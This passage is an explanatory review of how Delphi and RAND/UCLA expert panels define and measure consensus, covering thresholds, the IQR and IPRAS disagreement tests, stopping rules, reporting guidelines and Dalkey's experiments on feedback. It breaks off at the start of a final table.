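Percentage agreement doesn't depend on a quartile formula, and readers without statistical training can understand it. A high share of 4s and 5s also shows in one figure that the panel likes the statement and largely agrees about it. However, the researcher must decide where the favourable part of the scale begins. If it begins at 4, the percentage changes when a panellist moves from 4 to 3 but not when one moves from 3 to 1.

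The two approaches overlap. If more than 75% of a panel rates a statement 4 or 5, the lower quartile by the inclusive formula is at least 4, so the median is also at least 4 and the IQR is at most 1. Any statement that passes an 80% threshold therefore also passes the rule used by Kirschbaum and colleagues.

A statement that passes the rule on median and IQR can still fail a rule on percentage agreement. Suppose that five of eleven experts rate a statement 3 and six rate it 4. The median is 4 and the quartiles are 3 and 4, so the statement passes the rule on median and IQR. But only 55% of the experts favour it, none of them strongly, and most researchers who use percentage agreement would reject it.

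Neither approach accounts for how strongly a minority objects. With an 80% threshold, a fifth of the panel can give the lowest rating without changing the verdict. To prevent this, some of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed also cap the share of low ratings, for example at 15%.

### Same ratings, different verdicts

In the study by Vandelanotte and colleagues, the number of features that reached consensus depended heavily on the cut-off. After the second round, 25 of the 162 features met the strictest cut-off, an IQR of 0, and 150 met the most common one, an IQR of at most 1. After the third round, the counts were 120 and 162. With a cut-off of 1, the researchers would therefore have reported consensus on every feature, although the panel did not view every feature favourably.

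McGlinchey and colleagues changed their cut-off between rounds while updating a model of care for dying people. They had recruited many of the 160 panellists through the organisation that developed the model and expected the panel to be favourable, so in the first round they accepted only items with very high agreement. Of the 50 items, 43 passed, and the researchers reworded the other seven. The second round required only high agreement. All 50 items had met that standard in the first round, so using it from the start would have approved the whole model without rewording.

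Some researchers use the mean and standard deviation. *An evaluation index system for regional mobile SARS-CoV-2 virus nucleic acid testing* describes a panel that scored possible measures of testing capacity on a 10-point scale. To pass, a measure needed a mean of at least 7 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.25 on each of three criteria: importance, operability and sensitivity. This rule allows more disagreement about measures with higher means, since the standard deviation can be up to 1.75 when the mean is 7 and up to 2.25 when it is 9.

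The mean-based rule can also give the opposite verdict to the IQR. Statement C from the earlier table, which two of the twelve experts rated 1, passes both Shawahna's rule and the 80% agreement rule. Its mean is just high enough for the mean-based rule, but it fails because its coefficient of variation is 0.40, far above the limit.

The length of the scale matters as well. Schifano and Niederberger summarise two experiments. Lange and colleagues compared scales of 3, 5 and 9 points with the same 75% threshold and found the most consensus on the 9-point scale and the least on the 5-point scale. De Meyer and colleagues compared 3 points with 9 and also found more consensus on the longer scale. Scale length alone cannot explain either result, because the researchers counted different numbers of points as agreement on each scale. They might count three ratings on a 9-point scale but only one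 on a 3-point scale. Both teams concluded that a 3-point scale is easier to interpret and leads more directly to recommendations for clinical practice.

A 75% threshold means little unless the reader knows what share of the scale counts as agreement. Panellists who answered at random would reach 33% agreement on average if the top three of nine points counted, 40% if the top two of five did, and 20% if only the top point of five did.

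### A simulation of nine measures

Real studies rarely show how a measure of consensus depends on panel size, because researchers don't usually run the same survey with 6 experts and again with 50. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) simulated three-round Delphi surveys with panels of different sizes and a scale from 1 to 10.

In the first round every simulated expert chose a rating at random, with all ten ratings equally likely. The program then looked for clusters, meaning groups of three neighbouring ratings that many experts had chosen. Before each later round, every expert moved towards the average of the nearest cluster:

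new rating = g × cluster average + (1 − g) × old rating

The Group Conformity Index, g, is 0 for an expert who never changes an answer and 1 for an expert who fully adopts the cluster's view. With g at 0.5, an expert who answered 3 near a cluster averaging 5 would next answer 4. Results were rounded to whole numbers.

The standard survey had 12 questions, 20 experts and a g of 0.5. Birko and colleagues varied one of these at a time, using 6 to 40 questions, 6 to 50 experts and a g of 0 to 1. They ran each combination 1,000 times and took the median result. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of these medians for each measure. A gap of 0 means the survey's design made no difference. The IQR figures are divided by 9, the distance from one end of the scale to the other, to make them comparable with the other measures.

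| Measure | What it captures | Questions | Experts | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQR | Width of the middle half of the ratings | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.083 |
| Mode | Share choosing the most popular rating | 0.004 | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Clustered mode | Share in the most popular cluster | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs giving the same rating | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.480 |
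| Clustered pairwise agreement | Share of pairs in the same cluster | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.268 |
| Extremities version | Share of pairs together at the same end of the scale | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.504 |
| Conger's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, calculated differently | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.501 |
| De Moivre index | Share of questions with unanimous answers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

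The number of questions hardly mattered. The number of experts affected the IQR three times as much as it affected any other measure, with a gap of 0.396, or about 3.6 points on the 10-point scale. This gap is a shift in the typical IQR, unlike the sampling error of a small panel, which scatters results in both directions. A cut-off of 2 may therefore not be equally strict for 6 experts and for 50. Birko and colleagues published the size of the shift but not its direction, so researchers can't use it to adjust a cut-off.

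The order is reversed for conformity. The IQR changed least, by about three-quarters of a point, while the two kappas and pairwise agreement changed most. The small change counts against the IQR, because conformity brings the simulated experts together and a measure of consensus ought to register that. The likely explanation is the design of the simulation, in which experts move towards the nearest of several clusters. More of them then give identical ratings, so pairwise agreement rises, but the clusters remain apart. The quartiles often fall in different clusters, so they stay far from each other.

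The simulation's experts start from random ratings, whereas real panels often lean towards the upper end of the scale from the beginning, as McGlinchey and colleagues' panel did. The simulated experts also respond only to numbers, because Birko and colleagues could not model comments from other panellists, which they say play an important part in real changes of mind. The ranking of the measures is more useful than the exact figures, but even the ranking might change for a panel that mostly agrees at the start.

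### Stopping when the answers stop changing

A consensus rule can also decide when a study ends, but it usually doesn't. In Diamond and colleagues' sample of 100 studies, 23 ended because of consensus and 70 after a set number of rounds. Schifano and Niederberger found that 23% of the studies they reviewed stopped at consensus, 30% after a planned number of rounds, and 9% when the answers were stable, while 46% gave no clear reason.

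Stability means that the ratings barely change from one round to the next. The argument for stopping at that point is that the panel has given its final answer, whether or not its members agree. Suppose half the panel rates a statement 2, the other half rates it 8, and everyone repeats their rating in the next round. A researcher waiting for consensus would have no reason to stop, but one using stability could end the study and report a lasting disagreement.

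Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, treated consensus and stability as separate questions. Over three rounds, twelve panellists rated their agreement with eight statements and ranked the statements by importance. The researchers tracked consensus through rising percentages of agreement, shrinking ranges and standard deviations, and a falling number of comments. They used kappa to compare the importance rankings from different rounds and see how the panel's views were changing.

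Holey and colleagues show the results for one statement:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Median importance rank | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Range of ranks | 3 to 7 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Standard deviation of ranks | 1.78 | 1.03 | 0.60 |

By an 80% rule the panel had agreed in the first round, and the researchers could have stopped there. But the median rank changed in the second round and held steady only from the second to the third. The ranks still moved closer together between those last two rounds, so whether the panel was stable depends on whether the researcher looks at the median or the spread. Missing answers also complicate the comparison. In the second round 40% strongly agreed and 60% agreed, which is impossible with twelve answers, so some panellists must have skipped that round.

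Stable group figures can also hide changes in individual answers. If one panellist moves from 3 to 8 while another moves from 8 to 3, the median and IQR stay the same. Only comparing each panellist's answers across rounds reveals the change.

Researchers often remove statements as soon as they pass, which saves the panellists' time but, as Schifano and Niederberger point out, makes it impossible to know whether those judgments would have remained stable. Kirschbaum and colleagues accepted 28 statements after a single rating, and Vandelanotte and colleagues dropped 25 features from their last questionnaire because the IQR was already 0.

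An item that reaches the consensus threshold in one round can fall below it in the next. This happened during the development of *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a 2024 guideline on how to report consensus studies in biomedicine. A proposed item needed at least 80% of the votes in favour in at least two rounds. Four items passed in the first round but fell below 80% in the second. One of them, on reporting the involvement of patients and the public, won 87.5% of the votes in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. The eleven members of the steering committee voted unanimously to restore it to the guideline because they thought patient involvement was essential in many consensus studies and blamed the result partly on arguments about wording.

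Beiderbeck and colleagues suggest combining several stopping criteria and setting them before the study begins. Their survey on European football was to close after eight weeks, or earlier if the answers met thresholds for both agreement and stability. It ran the full eight weeks and ended with some statements still in dispute. A time limit protects panellists from endless questionnaires, but if a study reaches it without consensus, the panel may only have run out of time.

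### What reporting guidelines require

Researchers who follow the 35-item ACCORD checklist must explain how they defined consensus and why they chose that definition. They must also state whether statements that had met the definition went into later rounds, and report any departure from their original plan, including changes to the stopping criteria. For the final result, the guideline suggests summary statistics such as medians and ranges.

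*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate guideline, DELPHISTAR, which covers only Delphi studies but extends to the social sciences. An older guideline, CREDES, was written for palliative care. The 2026 guide *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends DELPHISTAR and names the other two as alternatives.

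Following a reporting guideline makes a study's consensus rule visible but doesn't determine which rule it uses. McGlinchey and colleagues and Shawahna both followed CREDES, but McGlinchey's team used four levels of agreement and changed its threshold between rounds, while Shawahna used a single pair of cut-offs throughout. The ACCORD guideline states that it does not prescribe how to conduct a study. Schifano and Niederberger want researchers to agree on a common definition of consensus across disciplines. They offer as one possible model a medical scale on which 95% counts as strong consensus, 75% as consensus and 50% as majority agreement.

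Such a standard would settle the threshold, but the verdict in a borderline case can also depend on the formula used to calculate the quartiles. The ACCORD checklist calls for a description of the quantitative methods, but none of its items mentions this formula.

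## The RAND/UCLA method for separating uncertainty from disagreement

A category like Shawahna's "equivocal" can hide a difference that is important to a doctor considering an operation. The experts may all think the benefits and harms are about equal, or half may want to operate while the other half expect more harm than good. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method has a separate test for disagreement. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the mid-1980s, and *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes it in detail.

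The developers wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures patients did not need and how often they withheld procedures patients did need. Clinical trials rarely cover the full range of patients doctors see, so the developers asked expert panels to fill the gaps. A procedure counts as appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside.

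### Two rounds and three bands

The researchers first review the medical evidence and write a list of scenarios, each describing one type of patient. For example, one might describe someone with two diseased coronary arteries, a low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.

The panel traditionally has nine members, who rate the procedure for every scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A rating of 5 can mean that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge.

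Panellists complete the first round at home without contacting one another. Unlike a classic Delphi panel, they then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each receives a sheet showing how the whole panel rated each scenario, with their own rating marked. They discuss the scenarios and rate them again individually.

The panellists meet to find out why their ratings differ. Fitch and colleagues distinguish real clinical disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from fatigue or misunderstanding, such as when panellists have different patients in mind. In one example from the manual, a scenario covered patients whose heart stress test was either negative or inconclusive. The panellists judged the two groups differently, so they split the scenario and rated each part. If cardiologists and heart surgeons still give opposite ratings after such changes, the disagreement is probably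 real.

The researchers then classify each scenario by its median rating and the result of the disagreement test:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement

An even number of ratings can produce a median of 3.5 or 6.5, which falls between two bands. Most researchers put it in the higher band, which favours the doctor's freedom to perform the procedure. Fitch and colleagues also describe putting both values in the middle band instead.

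Some studies add a third round, in which panellists rate whether an appropriate procedure is also necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it. A procedure is classed as necessary if its median rating in this round is at least 7, without disagreement.

*The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation* (Herman, Whitley and colleagues, 2019) reports the result of the disagreement test along with the verdicts. Nine experts had rated spinal manipulation for 450 types of patient with chronic low back pain who had not yet tried other adequate non-surgical care. The verdict was uncertain for 318 types (71%), but the experts disagreed about only one of these. For 23 of the 318, at least seven of the nine ratings fell in the same band. For the other 294, the ratings were more scattered but did not gather at opposite ends of the scale.

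### Counting the ratings at each end

The RAND researchers tried several definitions of disagreement for panels of nine on different data sets. The strictest required at least one rating of 1 and at least one of 9. A looser one required at least one rating from 1 to 3 and at least one from 7 to 9. Researchers could apply either definition after discarding the highest and lowest ratings. They settled on what Fitch and colleagues call the classic definition, which requires at least three of the nine ratings to fall from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

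Panels of other sizes need other numbers:

| Ratings | Disagreement: at least this many in 1–3 and as many in 7–9 | Agreement: at most this many outside the median's band |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 to 13 | 4 | 3 |
| 14 to 16 | 5 | 4 |

Ratings that meet neither definition count as indeterminate. Researchers seldom use the definition of agreement, because the final classification depends only on the median and on whether there is disagreement.

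The rule requires about a third of the panel at each end, and exactly a third only for panels of 9, 12 or 15. Three ratings are 38% of a panel of eight and 30% of a panel of ten, so the larger panel meets the definition more easily. RAND also wrote the rule as a statistical test of whether 90% of the ratings by similar experts would plausibly fall outside one of the outer bands. Under that test, four ratings at each end are enough for disagreement in a panel of 15, although the table requires five.

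Missing answers can change how many ratings at each end of the scale are needed for disagreement. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, 14 panellists rated advice on obtaining patients' consent to clinical studies, and the researchers counted only numerical ratings toward the panel size. If three panellists had answered "don't know" to an item, disagreement would have required four ratings at each end instead of five.

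### A limit that depends on where the ratings lie

Counting ratings at the ends of the scale creates a sharp boundary, so that a 7 counts as being at the upper end and a 6 does not, although panellists may hardly distinguish between them. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore looked for a continuous measure that would work for panels of any size and give the same results as the classic rule for panels whose size was a multiple of three.

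Their test has five steps:

1. Find the 30th and 70th percentiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest 30% of the ratings. The distance between them is the interpercentile range (IPR), the width of the middle 40% of the ratings.
2. Find the centre of that range by averaging the two percentiles.
3. Measure how far the centre is from 5, the middle of the scale. This distance is the asymmetry index.
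4. Calculate the allowed spread, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry (IPRAS): IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry index.
5. Compare the two. If the IPR is larger than the IPRAS, the panel disagrees.

Many researchers divide the IPR by the IPRAS and call the result the disagreement index. A value above 1 means disagreement.

*Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method* applies the test to a statement that 30 people rated for agreement. Two chose "unable to score", which left 28 ratings:

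| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The 30th percentile is 2 and the 70th is 6, so the IPR is 4. The centre of that range is 4, which is 1 away from 5, so the IPRAS is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.85. The IPR is larger than the IPRAS, so the panel disagrees, with an index of 4 / 3.85 = 1.04. The published example gives the median as 2, but the two middle ratings are both 3, so it should be 3. Both values are in the lowest band, so without the test for disagreement the method would have classed the statement as rejected.

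The classic rule gives a different result if disagreement requires a third of the ratings at each end, because the top band would then need at least ten ratings and has only seven.

### Where 2.35 and 1.5 came from

The Madrid team derived the formula by looking for the percentile range that best matched the classic rule's classifications, using ratings from panels of 9, 12 and 15 members. The range from the 30th to the 70th percentile came closest. That fits a rule that requires a third of the panel at each end, since the 30th percentile is then usually near the low group of ratings and the 70th near the high group.

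A single limit on the IPR did not work because, among the cases of disagreement, the IPR could be smaller when the ratings were balanced around 5 than when they leaned to one side. The team therefore made the limit grow with the distance from 5, and chose 2.35 and 1.5 because those values best reproduced the classic verdicts.

Suppose the middle 40% of the ratings run from 3 to 7 on one panel and from 1 to 5 on another. Both ranges are 4 points wide, but their positions on the scale give them different limits, 2.35 for the first and 5.35 for the second. Only the first range exceeds its limit, so only the first panel is in disagreement. Many of its members are for the procedure and many are against it, whereas most members of the second panel are against it or undecided.

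The formula can be rearranged to show what it requires. If the centre is below 5, a panel disagrees when

70th percentile > 5.63 + (30th percentile ÷ 7)

A panel whose 30th percentile is 1, 2 or 3 disagrees if its 70th percentile is above 5.8, 5.9 or 6.1 respectively. So a panel that leans against a procedure disagrees if roughly three in ten members rate it 6 or higher. A panel that leans in favour disagrees if its 30th percentile is below about 4. The test is therefore close to the old count of a third at each end, but with less strict boundaries.

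The method cannot classify a panel as disagreeing if the centre of its IPR is above about 6.6 or below about 3.4, because the scale ends before the IPR can reach the limit. For example, an IPR centred on 8 can be at most 2, but the limit is 6.85.

When the team compared the new test with the classic rule on 5,566 scenarios, the verdicts differed in 96, or fewer than 2%. In 75 of these, only the new test found disagreement, and in the other 21, only the classic rule did. Fitch and colleagues give an example of each case, both with twelve panellists.

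In one case, six panellists gave ratings from 1 to 3 and six gave ratings from 6 to 8, but only two of the higher ratings were 7 or more. The classic rule requires at least four ratings of 7 or more, so it finds no disagreement. The interpercentile range of 3.7 is just above the limit of 3.63, so the new test does find disagreement, which seems right.

The other example is less convincing. Eight panellists rated the procedure 1 to 3 and four rated it 7 or 8. This counts as disagreement under the classic rule, but the IPR of 3.5 is below the limit of 3.78, so the verdict changes from uncertain to inappropriate. Fitch and colleagues approve of the change because two-thirds of the panel gave low ratings, but a reader who sees only the new verdict wouldn't know that a third of the experts would have recommended the procedure.

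The result of that example also depends on which percentile formula the software uses. Fitch and colleagues' figures match the inclusive formula, which puts the 70th percentile at 5.8, although no panellist gave a rating between 3 and 7. The exclusive formula puts the 70th percentile at 7, so the IPR of 5 exceeds the limit of 3.1 and the same twelve ratings show disagreement.

The IPRAS has since spread beyond medical procedures. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures* (2026) used it to analyze experts' ratings of the effectiveness and feasibility of proposals to improve laboratory research. *Global learning opportunities within social innovation in health (GLOWS)* (2026) describes it as an alternative to arbitrary cut-offs. Its cut-off does adapt to the ratings, but the Madrid team fitted its constants to the classic rule, which the RAND researchers had chosen by judgment.

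The constants also apply only to a scale from 1 to 9. On a scale from 1 to 5, a panel in which half the members answer 2 and half answer 4 has an IPR of 2, less than 2.35 even before any adjustment.

Reports do not always calculate the index in the same way. *Development of prescribing indicators related to opioid-related harm in patients* (2024) describes dividing the median by the IPRAS, though this may be a slip in the wording. With that formula, a panel that unanimously answered 8 would have an index of 1.17 and would count as disagreeing. *A discharge summary adapted to the frail elderly to ensure transfer* (2010) divides the IPRAS by the IPR, so a value above 1 means consensus. Readers who compare indexes from different studies have to check which ratio each study used.

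### Both tests on the four statements

The table shows the results of both tests, using the inclusive formula, for the four statements that twelve hypothetical experts rated. For a panel of that size, the counting rule requires at least four ratings at each end of the scale for disagreement.

| Statement | Median | Ratings in 1–3 | Ratings in 7–9 | IPR | IPRAS | Disagreement index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
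| A | 7.5 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.16 | Appropriate |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 2.58 | 2.21 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 6.85 | 0 | Appropriate |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.35 | 2.04 | Uncertain, with disagreement |

For statement B, the 30th percentile is 2.3 and the 70th is 8. Their midpoint is 5.15, only 0.15 from the middle of the scale, so the method allows almost no extra spread. The two tests agree on all four statements.

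Statement C passes although two of the twelve experts gave it the lowest rating. It would have failed all of RAND's early definitions, even after the highest and lowest ratings were discarded, because a 1 and a 9 would remain.

B and D both count as disagreement, although the experts are in two camps on B and scattered over the whole scale on D. Fitch and colleagues deliberately use the term for both patterns. The result for D could change with a single rating. If one expert changed an 8 to a 6, the 70th percentile would fall from 7.4 to 6 and the index from 2.04 to exactly 1, which no longer counts as disagreement.

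Studies with real panels seldom find disagreement. In *Core outcome set for behavioural weight management interventions for adults with overweight*, Mackenzie, Ells and colleagues (2019) asked 38 people, including patients, staff and policymakers, to rate the importance of 148 measures for weight-loss programmes. The disagreement index was above 1 for only one measure, and for none of the 109 measures in the next round. The panel rated 102 of the original 148 measures as important, with medians of at least 7, where the method allows the widest spread of ratings before counting it as disagreement.

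### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this directly in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They formed three panels of nine experts for each of two procedures: hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart by surgery or by widening an artery. They chose the panellists at random from experts nominated by medical societies, with quotas to keep a mix of specialties. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

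The table shows how often the panels' verdicts matched, along with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Procedure | Verdict | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation | Inappropriate or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation | Necessary or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy | Inappropriate or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

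Agreement of 95% looks much better than a kappa of 0.52, probably because few coronary scenarios were inappropriate. If two panels each called 5% of scenarios inappropriate at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of all scenarios on average. Actual agreement of 95% would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classified as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's, while the share classified as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the method is "far from perfect", and that its criteria can help to compare populations but should not be the sole basis for an individual's care.

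Fitch and colleagues conjecture that the method is most reliable where the medical evidence is strong, as it was for coronary revascularisation, and less so for hysterectomy. They say this needs further study. The raw percentages fit their explanation, but the kappas for inappropriate use are nearly the same for the two procedures.

The later evidence is more favourable. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*, reviewed 37 studies. When researchers repeated the ratings for joint replacement, heart bypass surgery and carotid artery surgery, the kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Between different panels rating bypass surgery and hysterectomy, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. The 1998 study also reports 0.52 and 0.83, so the evidence on different panels may come largely from that study. Paul Shekelle, who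 led it, also co-wrote the review.

Herman and colleagues report much higher stability for a panel on back and neck pain that rated the same scenarios twice, almost three years apart. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.97. But the researchers had sent the experts their old ratings and asked for changes, so the correlation reflects how willing the experts were to revise their answers and gives little evidence of whether they would have given the same ratings without seeing their old ones.

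A reproducible verdict can still be wrong, and a few studies have compared the panels' verdicts with what later happened. In 1984, when there had been only one randomised trial of the carotid operation, a panel rated when the operation was appropriate. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that the trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations doctors actually performed, refuted none, and left the rest untested. In another study, patients for whom a panel considered coronary revascularisation necessary had a lower death rate if they received it, after adjustment for other differences.

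### Objections, and the refusal to force agreement

Critics object that the method's verdict depends on who sits on the panel, and good evidence supports this. Panels from a single specialty rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, doctors who perform the procedure give the highest ratings on average, followed by doctors in related specialties and then general practitioners. Fitch and colleagues respond by recommending mixed panels. That stops one specialty from dominating, but the median then depends on how many seats each specialty has.

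One or two panellists can also change a verdict near the edge of a band by moving their ratings slightly. In 1996, a Spanish panel produced about 90 apparent inconsistencies in some 2,000 scenarios on coronary revascularisation, and most were borderline cases of this kind. The researchers reconvened the panel, which unanimously agreed to change some of the verdicts, nearly always towards "appropriate". The panel made these changes as a group, although the method otherwise relies on individual ratings.

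Dalkey might have objected to the meeting, because he designed Delphi to keep talkative members from dominating. Fitch and colleagues say a skilled moderator can largely control this. They advise moderators never to ask a panellist directly why their rating differs from everyone else's, and to tell the panel at the start that the meeting is not meant to force a consensus. They do not regard the procedure as a consensus method, because its purpose is to detect whether experts agree.

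*SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, whose panels met behind closed doors until they agreed on a statement. Coulter and colleagues say this often reduced the statement to the lowest common denominator. Coulter worked at RAND, so he was not a neutral judge, but a RAND/UCLA panel can indeed leave a divisive question open and move on. A recent RAND manual describes the original Delphi method in similar terms, as a tool that RAND staff developed to help researchers explore whether experts agree.

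This answers the charge that the method manufactures agreement, at least in the method's rules, but panellists who see that they are outliers may still move towards the others. The method also depends on researchers holding the discussion that can separate misunderstandings from real disagreement. Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, found that only five of twelve online studies carried out the full procedure. Six had no discussion or did not report one, and five gave panellists no feedback between ratings.

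Critics of the definition of appropriateness object that it leaves out cost and patients' wishes. Herman and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving their panels evidence on both. The experts on low back pain changed only 11 of 7,200 ratings, and the experts on neck pain changed 162 of 8,184. Most of the experts nevertheless thought that patients' preferences could change a rating, and some commented that the individual patient's preference is what counts, which an average cannot show. Cost may matter more for expensive treatments than for spinal manipulation. In an earlier study of a drug given before orthopaedic surgery, the share of scenarios that experts rated appropriate fell from 66% to 53% when they took limited resources into account.

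## What showing the panel its median and range does

When a researcher sends a panel its median and IQR between rounds and asks outliers to explain their answers, the IQR can help produce the agreement it measures.

Many researchers want showing a panel its median and range to increase consensus. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to agreeing on what clinical trials should measure, treats feedback as the way to reconcile differing views and so increase consensus. In *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse* (2026), panellists saw the medians, the IQRs and their own earlier ratings, partly to help them reach consensus. In *Consensus on Integrated Care for Older People Among Dutch Experts* (2021), panellists also saw whether each item had already reached consensus. Feedback often leaves out panellists' arguments. In one review that Niederberger and Spranger summarise,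 58% of the studies that described their feedback gave only statistics, 40% gave statistics with comments and 2% gave only comments.

An IQR can shrink without anyone learning anything about the subject. In the table of twelve hypothetical experts, the ratings of Statement D on the 9-point scale had a median of 5 and quartiles of 2 and 8. Suppose every expert sees these numbers and moves their rating halfway to the median, with fractions allowed. The quartiles become 3.5 and 6.5, and the IQR falls from 6 to 3. After another such round, the median is still 5 and the IQR is 1.5, which meets Shawahna's limit of 2 for consensus.

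The experts might also converge because one of them made a convincing argument or knew a relevant fact, and the final IQR could be the same as if they had merely conformed. To tell learning from conformity, a researcher needs questions with known answers. Learning should bring the median closer to the truth, whereas conformity may only bring the answers closer together.

### Dalkey's experiments with factual questions

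In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and his RAND colleagues ran ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They collected about 13,000 answers to roughly 350 factual questions, such as how many suicides the United States recorded in 1967. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a reasonable guess. Between rounds they normally saw only the median and quartiles of their group's answers.

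Because the guesses differed so widely, Dalkey measured the error of a group's median as a ratio:

error = |ln(median ÷ true value)|

The error is 0 if the median equals the true value, about 0.7 if it is twice or half that value, and about 1.1 if it is three times or a third of it. He measured the spread of the answers as a standard deviation on the same logarithmic scale.

When Dalkey grouped the questions by spread, the average first-round error rose linearly with the spread. This supports the common belief that a group in close agreement is more likely to be right. But for individual questions the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. The errors were also larger than they would have been if the guesses had scattered randomly around the true value. The students tended to be wrong in the same direction, and a narrow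 spread does not reveal a shared mistake.

After feedback, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. In each of the eleven groups that produced these figures, at least as many medians improved as got worse. The improvement was small, though, and much smaller than the reduction in spread.

Dalkey also tested whether a second attempt improved answers without feedback. One group of students reconsidered 20 answers a day later without seeing any results, and 9 medians improved while 9 got worse. In a comparison group that saw its median and quartiles, 8 medians improved and 5 got worse. Another group reconsidered after half an hour without feedback, and 4 medians improved while 7 got worse. When that group then saw its statistics, 9 improved and 5 got worse. Dalkey thought this clearly showed that feedback caused the improvement,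 but 20 questions per comparison is too few to be sure.

Dalkey's evidence against discussion is weaker. In an experiment with 23 students, 8 of 20 medians improved after written feedback and 4 got worse. When the students then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered again, 9 medians improved and 8 got worse, so discussion added almost nothing. Dalkey also relied on a 1966 study by Campbell, in which anonymous groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups that could talk freely. Sackman objected that Campbell's discussion groups had no chair and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, which no sensible committee would do. Dalkey wanted more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

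### Who moves and who stays

Students whose first answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and made larger changes. Many students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, more than Dalkey would have expected if the median alone had attracted them. They seem to have found the edge of the range a convenient place to stop.

Dalkey called the students who kept their answer to a question "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts had mostly started near the median, and their first answers were more accurate on average. The group's mean can therefore improve even if the swingers only copy it. For example, if the true value is 100, four holdouts average 110 and six swingers average 160, the group's mean is 140. If the swingers then adopt 140, the group's mean becomes (4 × 110 + 6 × 140) ÷ 10 = 128, and its error falls from 40 to 28.

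The median changes only if someone crosses it. If every outlying panellist moves towards the median without crossing it, the IQR shrinks and the median stays the same. Under a rule like Shawahna's, a proposal with a high median and a wide IQR can therefore pass in the second round even though its median has not changed.

Copying explains only part of Dalkey's results. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and 125 in the second, which could not have happened if the swingers had only moved towards the group's mean. Dalkey described students who were reconsidering as pulled towards both the median and the true answer. The pull of the median was much stronger, but among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Some students apparently had relevant knowledge that they used only on the second attempt, though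 Dalkey could not say how feedback brought it out.

Less accurate students changed their answers more often. Women changed theirs more often than men, but the difference was much smaller among students with high scores on an intelligence test. When a group's first median was already very accurate, feedback made it less accurate on average. Dalkey therefore suggested that researchers skip the second round for any questions they could identify as probably answered well.

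### Too much convergence

Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much, because the gain in accuracy was not in proportion to the loss of spread. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, checked whether this also happened when nobody yet knew the answer. In May 1969, 151 students in eight groups forecast events in the following weeks and months, such as how many votes Georges Pompidou would win in the French presidential election. The researchers later found usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions and compared the results with those of earlier experiments on published facts.

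| | Facts in print | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
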